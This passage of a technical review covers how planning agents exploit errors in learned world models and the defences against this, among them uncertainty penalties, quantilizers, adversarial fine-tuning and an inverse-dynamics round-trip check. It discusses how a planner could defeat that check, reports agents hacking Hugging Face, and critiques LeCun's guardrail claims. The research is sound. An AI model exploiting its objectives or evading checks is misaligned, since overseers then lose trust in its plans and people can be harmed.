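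A planner could reasonably reward uncertainty that it can resolve by looking around and penalize uncertainty that comes from missing training data, provided it could tell them apart. In the kitchen, the variance is of the first kind because it reflects what the camera has not yet seen. Ensemble disagreement is of the second kind, and an agent that can't retrain its model gains nothing by visiting states where the ensemble disagrees. Papers don't always separate the two. Arnez and Gomez-Villa interpret ensemble disagreement in planners like PLDM as a rough stand-in for information gain, which an agent would want more of, although PLDM penalizes it. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to later work.

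### Keeping actions and states near the data

The simplest way to stay near the data is to limit each action to the range that occurs in the recordings. Tian and colleagues tested this *clipping* on three tasks with CEM:

| Task | Success without clipping | Success with clipping | Adversarial rate without clipping | Adversarial rate with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.52 | 52% | 37% |
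| Cube | 0.64 | 0.61 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7% | 1% |

Clipping actions helps on Wall, where many bad plans contain oversized actions, but not on Cube, where the bad plans consist mostly of actions of ordinary size. On TwoRoom, clipping removes almost all of the exploitation but lowers the success rate, presumably because it also rules out some large movements that would have worked.

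A better limit would apply to whole sequences of states and actions. Boney and colleagues, whose reactor plan exceeded its pressure limit, built one from a *denoising autoencoder*. They added random noise to short windows of recorded states and actions and trained a network $g$ to restore the originals. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal network satisfies

$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)$$

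where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The correction $g(x) - x$ therefore points toward regions where data are more common. The planner subtracts $\|g(x) - x\|^2$ from the predicted return, which discourages windows that the network wants to change a lot. This regularization improved planning with both gradient-based and gradient-free optimizers, and the agents learned faster early in training.

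The size of the correction is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Suppose half of the recordings pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right. Exactly between the two groups, the pulls toward them cancel, so the correction is zero even though no recording passes there. A planner that follows the direction of the correction would tend to leave that point, but one that uses only its size isn't penalized for staying there.

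In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling Through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) applied a related idea to DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and used it to detect predicted states unlike the training data, so the planner could avoid action sequences that led to them. They report that this made planning work with less training data.

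In Tian and colleagues' tests, novelty scores did little to separate failing plans from working ones on Wall and Cube. A penalty based on a score that detects failures poorly can still be useful, since the planner only needs it to rank the candidate plans for one problem a little better. But a score that depends only on the predicted states can't detect when a plan's actions would not produce those states, if the states themselves are ordinary.

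### Pessimistic critics

A learned critic needs its own safeguard because the policy keeps choosing actions whose values the critic overestimates. A common one is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. In the earlier example, choosing the highest-rated of ten equally good actions, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, gave an average overestimate of 1.54. Using the lower of two independent estimates for each action reduces this to about 0.67. If the two critics make identical errors, it stays at 1.54.

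Taking the lower estimate makes the critic undervalue actions in states where the policy has little choice, because the lower of two such estimates for a single action is too low by 0.56 on average. This method also doesn't fully prevent overestimation in practice. TD-MPC2 already computes its training targets from the lower of two critics drawn from an ensemble of five, but *TD-M(PC)²* found persistent overestimation.

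Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) changes the training objective instead. It lowers the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy favours and raises them for actions in the recordings. An action can then get a high estimate only if it has support in the data or the data strongly suggest that it is good. For a planner that searches at run time, training would ideally lower the estimates for actions that the planner itself proposes, since those are the actions the critic will have to score.

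### Generating whole trajectories from the data

A planner can generate plans that resemble the data from the start, instead of searching freely and penalizing unusual plans. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model on complete recorded trajectories. The model begins with random noise and removes it step by step until the result looks like one of these trajectories, a whole sequence of states and actions.

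To make the trajectories useful as well as realistic, the planner adds the gradient of a learned return estimate at each denoising step. This approximates sampling from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R$ is its estimated return and $\lambda$ is a temperature. A trajectory that is nearly impossible under the data needs an enormous estimated return to become likely. All the steps come out together, so the planner doesn't feed one prediction into the next, which reduces the compounding of errors.

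Exploitation can still occur in two ways. If $\lambda$ is small, the estimated return dominates and sampling moves toward errors in that estimate, as in any hard search. The generated actions may also not lead to the states generated with them, since nothing in the sampling forces them to.

### MPPI as a search with a KL penalty

MPPI has a similar form. Let $p_0$ be the distribution from which the planner draws its candidates, and suppose it looks for a new distribution $p$ that has a low average cost without moving far from $p_0$:

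$$\min_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[\hat J(a)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^*(a) \;\propto\; p_0(a)\, e^{-\hat J(a)/\lambda}$$

The exponential weights in MPPI are this solution, computed for a finite sample of candidates. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $p_0$, so a single round of MPPI is already a conservative search.

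How much this protects the agent depends on the reference distribution $p_0$. In ordinary MPPI, $p_0$ is random noise around the current plan, so staying near it doesn't ensure that the plan stays near the training data. The reference also moves when the planner runs several rounds. If each round used the previous round's result as its reference, 30 rounds would multiply the exponentials into $e^{-30\hat J(a)/\lambda}$, which is the same as one round at a thirtieth of the temperature. This may help explain why MPPI with DINO-WM on Wall had an adversarial rate of 68%, the highest of all the combinations tested.

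A policy that copies the recorded behaviour is a better reference for planning. Bakshi and Bose planned around such a policy, but their robots still performed worse at a low temperature than with gentle search. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed, even if the reference is good.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed the *quantilizer*, which controls the probability of each plan directly. It starts from a trusted distribution $p_0$ over plans, for example a policy that imitates careful human drivers. It ranks the plans by predicted score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability under $p_0$, and samples one of them in proportion to $p_0$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a planner that takes the highest-scoring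 plan available.

A kept plan becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other plan gets probability zero. For any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[h]$$

Suppose $q = 0.1$ and one in 10,000 of the imitation policy's plans causes a collision. The quantilizer samples 100 plans, keeps the best 10 and executes one of these at random. Its collision rate is at most about one in 1,000, however wrong the score is. Taking the best of 100 plans instead could raise the rate to one in 100, and taking the best of 9,000 could raise it to about 59%. The quantilizer can also draw 9,000 samples without weakening its bound, because it would keep the best 900 and still choose among them at random.

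The bound says nothing about how well the plan performs, so the choice of $q$ still matters. In the rare-mistake example, where one plan in 100 is badly overrated, the expected results for a quantilizer with many candidates are:

| $q$ | Chance of choosing a mistake | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | -0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.42 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 1.32 |
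| 0.02 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 100% | -2.00 |

At $q = 0.1$, the result is better than the 1.21 that ordinary best-of-n reached at its best sample size, and adding candidates doesn't make it worse. If $q$ is as small as the fraction of badly overrated plans, every kept plan is badly overrated. A designer therefore has to choose $q$ well above that fraction, which is usually unknown.

Using quantilizers in robots requires a trusted distribution that is already safe, and the random pushes from which CEM starts are not. The factor of $1/q$ also applies to each decision, so it compounds when an agent replans. With $q = 0.1$, a harmful sequence of choices can be up to 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy after two decisions, and up to ten billion times as likely after ten. Applying the method once to a complete plan avoids this compounding, but the agent then loses the corrections that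 come from replanning.

### What conservatism costs

Every method that avoids unfamiliar plans also avoids good unfamiliar plans, and how much performance this loses depends on the method. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving agents recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, then rewarding them for jumping as they ran. They also gave agents recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and rewarded them for running at an angle of 30 degrees.

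| Method | Cheetah, jumping | Four-legged robot, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded trajectory | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 2,971 | 14 |
| Learned model with uncertainty penalty | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Best of three methods that stay near recorded behaviour | 1,070 | 2,333 |

The methods that stayed near the recorded behaviour did not clearly beat the best recorded trajectory on either task. The uncertainty penalty let the agent go beyond the recordings where the networks still predicted reliably, and on the angled run it prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. This is the main argument for penalizing estimated model error instead of distance from the data. The approach requires an estimate that correctly identifies where the model is reliable, and MOPO's failure on the expert Hopper recordings suggests that the estimate may not do so.

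Designers have to tune the weight on the uncertainty penalty. If it is too low, the search exploits the model's errors, and if it is too high, the planner chooses whatever it can predict best, which for many robots is standing still. Designers usually tune the weight by executing plans made with different weights on separate problems, which requires a simulator or safe real-world trials before deployment.

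Some loss of return is unavoidable for any method that learns only from fixed recordings. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments, where the recordings omit part of what the best policy does, every such method loses as much return as MOReL's guarantee allows, up to a logarithmic factor. In their experiments, replacing a partly trained policy's recordings with the same amount of random behaviour lowered MOReL's return on the simulated four-legged robot from 3,663 to 1,001.

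## Can the model be hardened, or the plan checked, before acting?

Uncertainty penalties and conservative planning leave the world model's errors in place and try to keep the search away from them. Engineers can also retrain the model so that it has fewer errors to exploit, change how the search uses the model, or compare a plan with the model's own predictions before the agent executes it. Replanning works after the agent has acted.

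### Training against worst-case errors

Agrawal and colleagues, who found that a gradient-based planner exploited DINO-WM on PointMaze, fine-tuned the model in two ways. *Adversarial world modeling* borrows a defence from image classification. For each recorded transition, it looks for a small change to the latent state and the action that makes the prediction as bad as possible, and then trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

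$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \big\|\mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ limit how far any single number can change. Solving the inner maximization exactly would be slow, so the method takes one step. It starts from a random change within the limits, computes the gradient of the prediction error, moves every number by $1.25\,\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error, and clips the total change to $\pm\epsilon$. This takes two backward passes per update instead of one. Using two or three smaller steps took more computation and gave no consistent improvement.

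If the error stays below some $\eta$ for every allowed change, two predictions inside the limits can differ by at most $2\eta$, so the planner can't move the predicted state far by slightly adjusting a recorded action. This holds only close to the recorded data, and a planner may go much further away.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models on 50 problems per task:

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, model retrained on planner's rollouts | Gradient planner, adversarially fine-tuned model | CEM, original model |
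|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial fine-tuning made gradient-based planning about as good as CEM, and on Push-T the gradient-based planner took less than a tenth of CEM's time. It solved three more problems out of 50 than CEM on PointMaze and five more on Reacher, but chance could explain these differences. The comparison doesn't include CEM with the fine-tuned model on these tasks, so it doesn't show whether the training also helps sampling planners.

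After adversarial fine-tuning, the gap between predicted and true cost shrank on PointMaze, and the predicted cost on Push-T became a smoother function of the actions, with fewer local minima. But the agent replanned after the first step of every plan, ten times in all, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a single search ends in an adversarial plan.

The drawback of this method is that the training target stays the same when the action changes, so the model in effect learns that slightly different actions lead to the same result. That is nearly true for a ball rolling across a floor, but not for a gripper at the edge of an object, where a millimetre determines whether it catches. On the Wall task, success fell when the changes to the latent state were too large.

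### More data or better data?

The other method, *online world modeling*, retrains the model on simulator recordings of the planner's action sequences. It adapts DAgger, which retrains a policy on the situations the policy itself gets into.

This should work if the planner succeeds only by reaching states that the model has never seen. It helped on PointMaze, as the table shows, but not on Push-T or Wall. Even on PointMaze, it did not shrink the gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that data coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and computation alone will not make gradient-based planning viable. They instead attribute the gap to the shape of the cost function, which adversarial training smooths and the extra rollouts barely changed.

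The experiment may be too weak to support such a general conclusion. Fine-tuning lasted one epoch, on 500 to 6,000 rollouts depending on the task. The planner can also look for remaining errors after each round of retraining, as the attackers did against KataGo, so a fair test would repeat planning and retraining until the gap stops changing.

The mislabelled positions on Wall seem to point the other way, because there the data were the problem. Tian and colleagues corrected the labels in two ways, with the simulator and by reading the positions off the recorded images, and fine-tuned the released model on each version:

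| Model | CEM success after a full search | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned, labels corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Fine-tuned, labels corrected from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

In a control on 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 0.84 with corrected labels and 0.42 with the original ones, so the gain came from the correction, not the extra training.

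The two results are compatible, because recordings of new places do not cancel a false rule that the model has learned from thousands of old recordings. The planners and tests also differ. Agrawal and colleagues used gradients with frequent replanning, which hides many bad plans, while Tian and colleagues executed a single CEM plan to the end. Agrawal's group also ran its experiments before the labelling error was discovered. If their simulator rollouts contained correct positions, online world modeling should have repaired part of the error on Wall, but success stayed at 80%. Running the gradient-based planner on the corrected model would show whether the gap on Wall closes or a rough cost function keeps it open.

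New data may also help more when they target the model's mistakes, at least when the model had little data to begin with. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, trained models on 5% of the usual recordings for Reacher and Cube. They then looked for actions close to the recorded ones that the model wrongly rated as better explanations of the recorded outcome, executed them in the simulator and added the results to the training data. This improved planning more than adding the same number of randomly altered actions from the same starting states.

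### Blocking part of the gradient

A planner can also leave the model unchanged and stop using the derivatives that mislead its search. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, February 2026) introduced GRASP, a planner that does this.

Ordinary gradient-based planning optimizes only the actions and computes each predicted state from the one before. GRASP also optimizes the intermediate states $s_1, \dots, s_{T-1}$, and penalizes any mismatch between a state and the model's prediction from the previous one. The planner can then evaluate all the steps in parallel, and the derivatives no longer pass through a long chain of predictions.

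The extra freedom creates a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal, set the action to zero, and moved each state a small step along the gradient. The model then predicted that each altered state, though almost identical to the original, would reach the goal in one step. Altering a latent state this way closely resembles making an adversarial image.

GRASP therefore treats each state as a constant when it enters the model, marked by a bar in the formula, and lets the gradient flow only to the action:

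$$\mathcal{L}(s, a) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\|\mathrm{pred}(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\|\mathrm{pred}(\bar s_t, a_t) - z_g\big\|_2^2$$

The first sum keeps the states consistent with the model. The second, with weight $\gamma$, pulls every predicted state toward the goal, because otherwise nothing would push the actions toward it. The planner also adds random noise to the states to escape poor local minima.

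Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable objective can both have exactly the model's feasible trajectories as its minima and ignore how the model's output depends on its input state. GRASP blocks the gradient through the states, so its objective ignores that dependence and its minima may be infeasible under the model. To correct for this, every 100 iterations the planner rolls the actions out from the initial state and takes 25 ordinary gradient steps, with nothing blocked. On Push-T problems with a horizon of 40, it succeeded 59.0% of the time with these steps and 1.6% without them. Letting the gradient flow through the states all the time gave 46.6%.

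The comparison with other planners depends on the horizon. On Push-T, 500 trials per setting gave:

| Horizon | CEM | Ordinary gradient planner | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

GRASP does better than CEM on long plans and slightly worse on short ones, and every planner fails on most of the longest problems.

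These numbers may not measure what a user cares about, because Psenka and colleagues write that all their metrics measure success "under the learned world model". Taken literally, this means that a plan that succeeds only because of the model's errors still counts as a success, and the table shows only which planner does best in the model. Executing the same plans in the simulator would show whether blocking the gradient reduces exploitation or just makes the search more efficient. In either case, the actions can still exploit the model, because the planner still follows their gradients.

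### Stopping the search early

Stopping the search early needs no new training and saves computation. Its weakness, as the round-by-round tests on Wall showed, is that the same stopping point has to be used for every problem. On TwoRoom, stopping at the round that Tian and colleagues chose using separate problems gave 0.77, the same as the full search.

Some engineers already stop the search early, perhaps without meaning to prevent exploitation. DINO-WM's released procedure for the Wall task with replanning ends each search after 10 rounds, just before success begins to fall, so a benchmark run this way would not show the decline.

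### Reading the actions back from the predicted states

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan comes with a prediction to check it against. If the actions lead to the predicted states, it should be possible to infer the actions from those states. Tian and colleagues based the *round-trip check* on this idea.

They train a small network $g$, an *inverse-dynamics model*, on consecutive frames from the world model's own training recordings. It takes two successive latent states and estimates the action between them. During planning, $g$ reads the actions back from the predicted states of each candidate, and the planner adds any mismatch to the cost:

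$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2, \qquad \tilde J(a) = \hat J(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat J)}{\sigma(r)}\; r(a)$$

The world models in these tests predict one latent state for every five actions, so each $a_t$ is a block of five actions and $s(a_t)$ is their sum. The factor $\sigma(\hat J)/\sigma(r)$, the ratio of the two standard deviations across the candidates, puts the mismatch on the same scale as the predicted cost. The weight $\beta$ is the only setting to tune, and Tian and colleagues chose it on about 50 separate problems per task.

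Let $\lambda = \beta\,\sigma(\hat J)/\sigma(r)$ be the total weight. Suppose the model gives an adversarial plan a lower predicted cost than a good one. The planner nevertheless prefers the good plan when

$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{good}})\big] \;>\; \hat J(a^{\text{good}}) - \hat J(a^{\text{adv}})$$

If the good plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.05, and the adversarial one has a cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.25, any $\lambda$ above 1 gives the good plan the lower total. The check only has to rank the candidates for one problem a little better than the model does alone, not recognize bad plans in general.

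**Why only the sum.** A dot that moves 2 units in the first action of a block and then rests ends up where a dot does that rests first and moves 2 units in the last action. The two latent states are the same in both cases, so no network can tell which sequence occurred. Suppose a network tries to recover all $k$ actions of a block, and write $e_1, \dots, e_k$ for its errors on the single actions and $\bar e$ for their average. Its total squared error is then

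$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|e_j\|^2 \;=\; k\,\|\bar e\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|e_j - \bar e\|^2$$

The first part depends only on how well the network recovers the sum of the block, and the second on how it divides that sum among the actions. Suppose the plan is 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the network answers 0.4 for each action. The sums agree, so the first part is zero, but the second is 3.2. The planner would penalize a good plan for how it divides the movement, which its predicted states can't reveal. On TwoRoom, a network explained 96% of the variance in the sums of the blocks, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average does. Giving it over twenty times as many parameters hardly helped.

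The sum of the actions is the right target only when their effects add up, as they do for movements. On Reacher, the actions are joint torques, and their effects depend on how the arm is already moving.

### Where the check helps and where it hurts

The table shows success after one full search, without replanning. Rows are ordered by the unaided planner's adversarial rate, from highest to lowest.

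| World model | Task | Planner | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
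| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The first seven planners, which lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, all improved. On Wall with CEM and DINO-WM, the check cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% and came close to the 0.82 of the model with corrected labels, though it doesn't require knowing that the labels were wrong. It did better than the ensemble penalty, which reached 0.61, and takes far less computation. The network trained in 4.5 minutes on Wall and 15 on Cube, and added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively.

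The network can catch the effect of the faulty recordings even though it was trained on them, probably because the fault is consistent. In the recordings, the image always moves twice as far as the position label. The predicted states of a good plan on Wall follow the same pattern, so the network infers roughly the right action from them. An adversarial plan makes both the image and the label match the goal, a combination that the recordings don't contain, and its oversized actions don't agree with those the network infers.

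Among the six planners that were already sound, five did slightly or clearly worse with the check. The largest drop was from 0.67 to 0.52, on Push-T with JEPA-WM. When the model already ranks the plans correctly, the penalty can only leave the choice unchanged or make it worse, by favoring a poorer plan with a small mismatch over a good one with a large mismatch. Pushing a block may often produce large mismatches, since the same hand movement has different results depending on whether the hand touches the block.

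Tian and colleagues therefore recommend the check only for planners with a high adversarial rate. Across fourteen settings, the gain from the check tended to grow with that rate (rank correlation 0.85). But measuring the rate means executing plans, including bad ones, so a designer needs a simulator or safe trials. They use the mismatch only to rank candidates and give no threshold above which an agent should refuse to act.

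### Two related methods

ACID, which Seo, Kim and Kwak proposed in July 2026, already penalized plans whose actions don't match those inferred from the predicted states. According to Tian and colleagues, Seo, Kim and Kwak reported gains on four world models. ACID assumes that two successive states determine each action between them. The two methods have the same target when the world model predicts a state after every action, and differ only when one state covers a block of actions.

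Tian and colleagues tested ACID's target with their own network, at the weights that ACID's paper reported:

| Method | Wall, one plan | Cube, one plan | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Checking each action | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Checking the sum of each block | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Checking each action still helps in most cases, but it does harm on Wall with replanning. On Wall with one plan, doubling the check's weight also lowered success from 0.64 to 0.52, as we would expect if much of the penalty is noise. These results come from a rival group's version of ACID, so they support the argument about sums better than a verdict on ACID itself.

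*Action-consequence alignment*, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, moves the comparison from planning into training. Let $E(a) = \|\mathrm{pred}(z_t, a) - z_{t+1}\|^2$ be the prediction error if the recorded action is replaced by $a$ while the recorded outcome stays the same. With a correct model of a deterministic world, no action explains the outcome better than the one that caused it. The method takes one step of length $\rho$ toward a lower error,

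$$\hat a_t = a_t - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_a E(a_t)}{\|\nabla_a E(a_t)\|}$$

and adds a penalty if, on average over a batch of training examples, the alternatives have lower errors than the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACA}} = \max\Big(0,\; \text{average of } \big[E(a_t) - E(\hat a_t)\big]\Big)$$

Adversarial world modeling does the opposite of action-consequence alignment and looks for changes that raise the error. For small steps, the two penalties are nearly the same because both shrink the gradient of the error with respect to the action. Once the model is accurate, action-consequence alignment has nothing left to penalize, but adversarial world modeling still penalizes the model for predicting a different outcome when the action changes slightly, even if that prediction is right.

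Wang and colleagues added the penalty to LeWorldModel and to SMWM, a similar model that learns to recover actions from its latent states. They then executed single plans of 25 steps without replanning:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With alignment | SMWM | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, strict scoring | 37.0% | 39.6% | 25.8% | 67.2% |
| Reacher | 36.6% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 39.6% |
| Push-T | 76.6% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
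| Cube, strict scoring | 22.0% | 23.8% | 45.2% | 47.2% |

Strict scoring on TwoRoom requires a path through the door that never touches the wall. Apart from the large gain with SMWM under this scoring, most gains are about as large as the variation between planner runs with different random seeds. Each row compares single training runs, and Wang and colleagues tuned the new penalty's two settings for each task. They did not execute the plan after each round of search, so it is unknown whether the method prevents success from falling during a long search or just improves the model.

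### What replanning can repair

An agent that replans sees its actual state and can correct a bad plan, provided the first attempt has not made the problem harder. In Wall, the agent is a dot in a room, so a failed attempt wastes little more than time. CEM's first plan solved 0.54 of the problems under the released procedure, and the second brought the total to 0.88. With the round-trip check, the first plan solved 0.66, but the total after two plans was almost the same, 0.89.

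On Cube, replanning recovered much less. Success was 0.64 after a single full search, 0.70 with replanning, and 0.81 with both replanning and the check. A failed plan on Cube may drop the cube far from its target, and the next search uses the same world model with the same errors.

None of these tasks has an irreversible step. A robot that spills a liquid or hits a person can't undo the harm with a better second plan, which may be why wrong dynamics reduced safety more than task completion for the robots of Khattar and colleagues. Frequent replanning also adds searches, and if each had an independent 10% chance of ending in a harmful plan, ten searches would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. Executing only the first step of each plan reduces the danger, since many bad plans start harmlessly. But some do harm in the first step, so irreversible actions have to be checked beforehand.

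### Could a planner defeat the check?

The planner minimizes the mismatch $r$ together with the predicted cost. As with an uncertainty penalty, it can therefore find plans that satisfy both and still fail. Tian and colleagues tested a mild form of this by giving the search more candidates or more rounds:

| Search | Wall, CEM | Wall, with check | Cube, CEM | Cube, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
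| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On Wall, doubling the number of rounds lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, which is still far better than without the check. We would expect this decline if a longer search starts to find bad plans that pass the check. There was no such decline on Cube.

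A stronger test would use a gradient-based planner, which could lower the predicted cost and the mismatch directly because both the world model and the inverse-dynamics network are differentiable. Gradient-based planners exploited DINO-WM where CEM did not. Tian and colleagues ran the check only with CEM and MPPI, on plans for simple simulated bodies. They also trained their network only on real frames, never on predicted states that a planner had optimized against it. Apparently nobody has tried to defeat the check with gradients, or tested it on robots with dozens of joints, where the planner has a much larger space of actions to search.

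For a dot that moves in two dimensions, a block of five actions contains ten numbers, but the check tests only two sums, one for each dimension. This leaves the planner eight degrees of freedom to vary without changing the sums, for instance by adding large opposite movements that cancel out. If the world model mispredicts such a block but the predicted movement still fits the sums, the mismatch stays small.

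The check also misses errors that are consistent with the actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a dot can pass through a wall, the predicted states move by exactly the distance the actions specify, so the network recovers the right sum and the plan passes. The check can show that a predicted movement fits the planned actions, but not that the movement is possible in the world. Catching this kind of error takes correct data about walls, or a rule about walls that doesn't come from the model.

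## Can a planning agent's built-in safety constraints fail the same way?

LeCun puts rules about what an agent must not do into its cost, as terms that rise when a predicted state is dangerous, and argues that this makes the agent safe by design. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calls these terms *guardrail objectives* and describes them as immutable. The planner minimizes a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, plus the guardrail objectives, which it applies to every predicted state along the way. An agent that plans at several levels, for instance by first deciding to go to the airport and then working out how to get down to the street, has guardrails at each level.

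In the slides, LeCun promises systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that teaches a language model to behave well, and he considers it unreliable. If each word the model produces has a probability $e$ of making the answer incorrect, an answer of $n$ words is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 words, that is 37%. He considers a planning agent steerable because it chooses its actions by minimizing its objectives.

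He repeated the claim in almost the same words in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On its website, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, his company AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", with industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses.

In October 2026, LeCun commented on a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents did what their operators had asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul on 12 October, he said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language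 model completely, and that objective-driven systems could evaluate safety constraints before they act (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). He said this is not simple but called it an engineering problem. At the same event, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

These remarks combine two remedies, better sandboxes and guardrail objectives. A better sandbox would contain either a language model or a planner, so the incidents are evidence for stronger containment. They provide little evidence about guardrail objectives, because the agents were not planners of LeCun's kind. We would also expect a planner with a flawed cost to do exactly what its operators asked.

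LeCun argued in his Seoul talk, quoted in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), that nobody can make sure a system will act safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions. That is a good reason to want a world model, but a guardrail also needs the predictions to be right for the plan that the search returns. In the Harvard slides, LeCun lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve, along with learning the cost modules. His conclusion that guardrails can make systems "safe by construction" therefore depends on unsolved research problems.

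### What a guardrail measures

Let $G(z)$ be a guardrail that is above zero when state $z$ is dangerous. The agent can't observe future states, so it evaluates $G(\hat z_t)$ on predicted ones. Suppose a robot carries a hot pan through a kitchen where a child is playing. The encoder may miss the child if a counter half hides them. If the encoder detects the child, the predictor may still wrongly predict that the child will stay put. Even if both are right, $G$ may give a crouching child a low score because its training images showed adults standing. Setting $G$ in advance prevents the agent from changing the rule, but it doesn't correct any of these errors.

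A safety margin can make up for prediction errors of known size. If $G$ changes by at most $L_G$ per unit of latent distance and the prediction after $t$ steps is off by at most $e_t$, then

$$G(z_t) \;\le\; G(\hat z_t) + L_G\, e_t$$

The real state is therefore safe whenever $G(\hat z_t) \le -L_G\, e_t$. For example, if a robot's latent state is its position in metres and its guardrail requires it to stay one metre away from people, then $L_G = 1$. With the error growth from the earlier example, where each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds 0.01, the robot must plan to stay 1.06 metres away after 5 steps and 1.98 metres away after 25. The guarantee requires a limit on the error for every plan the search might return, and nobody has such a limit for a learned model.

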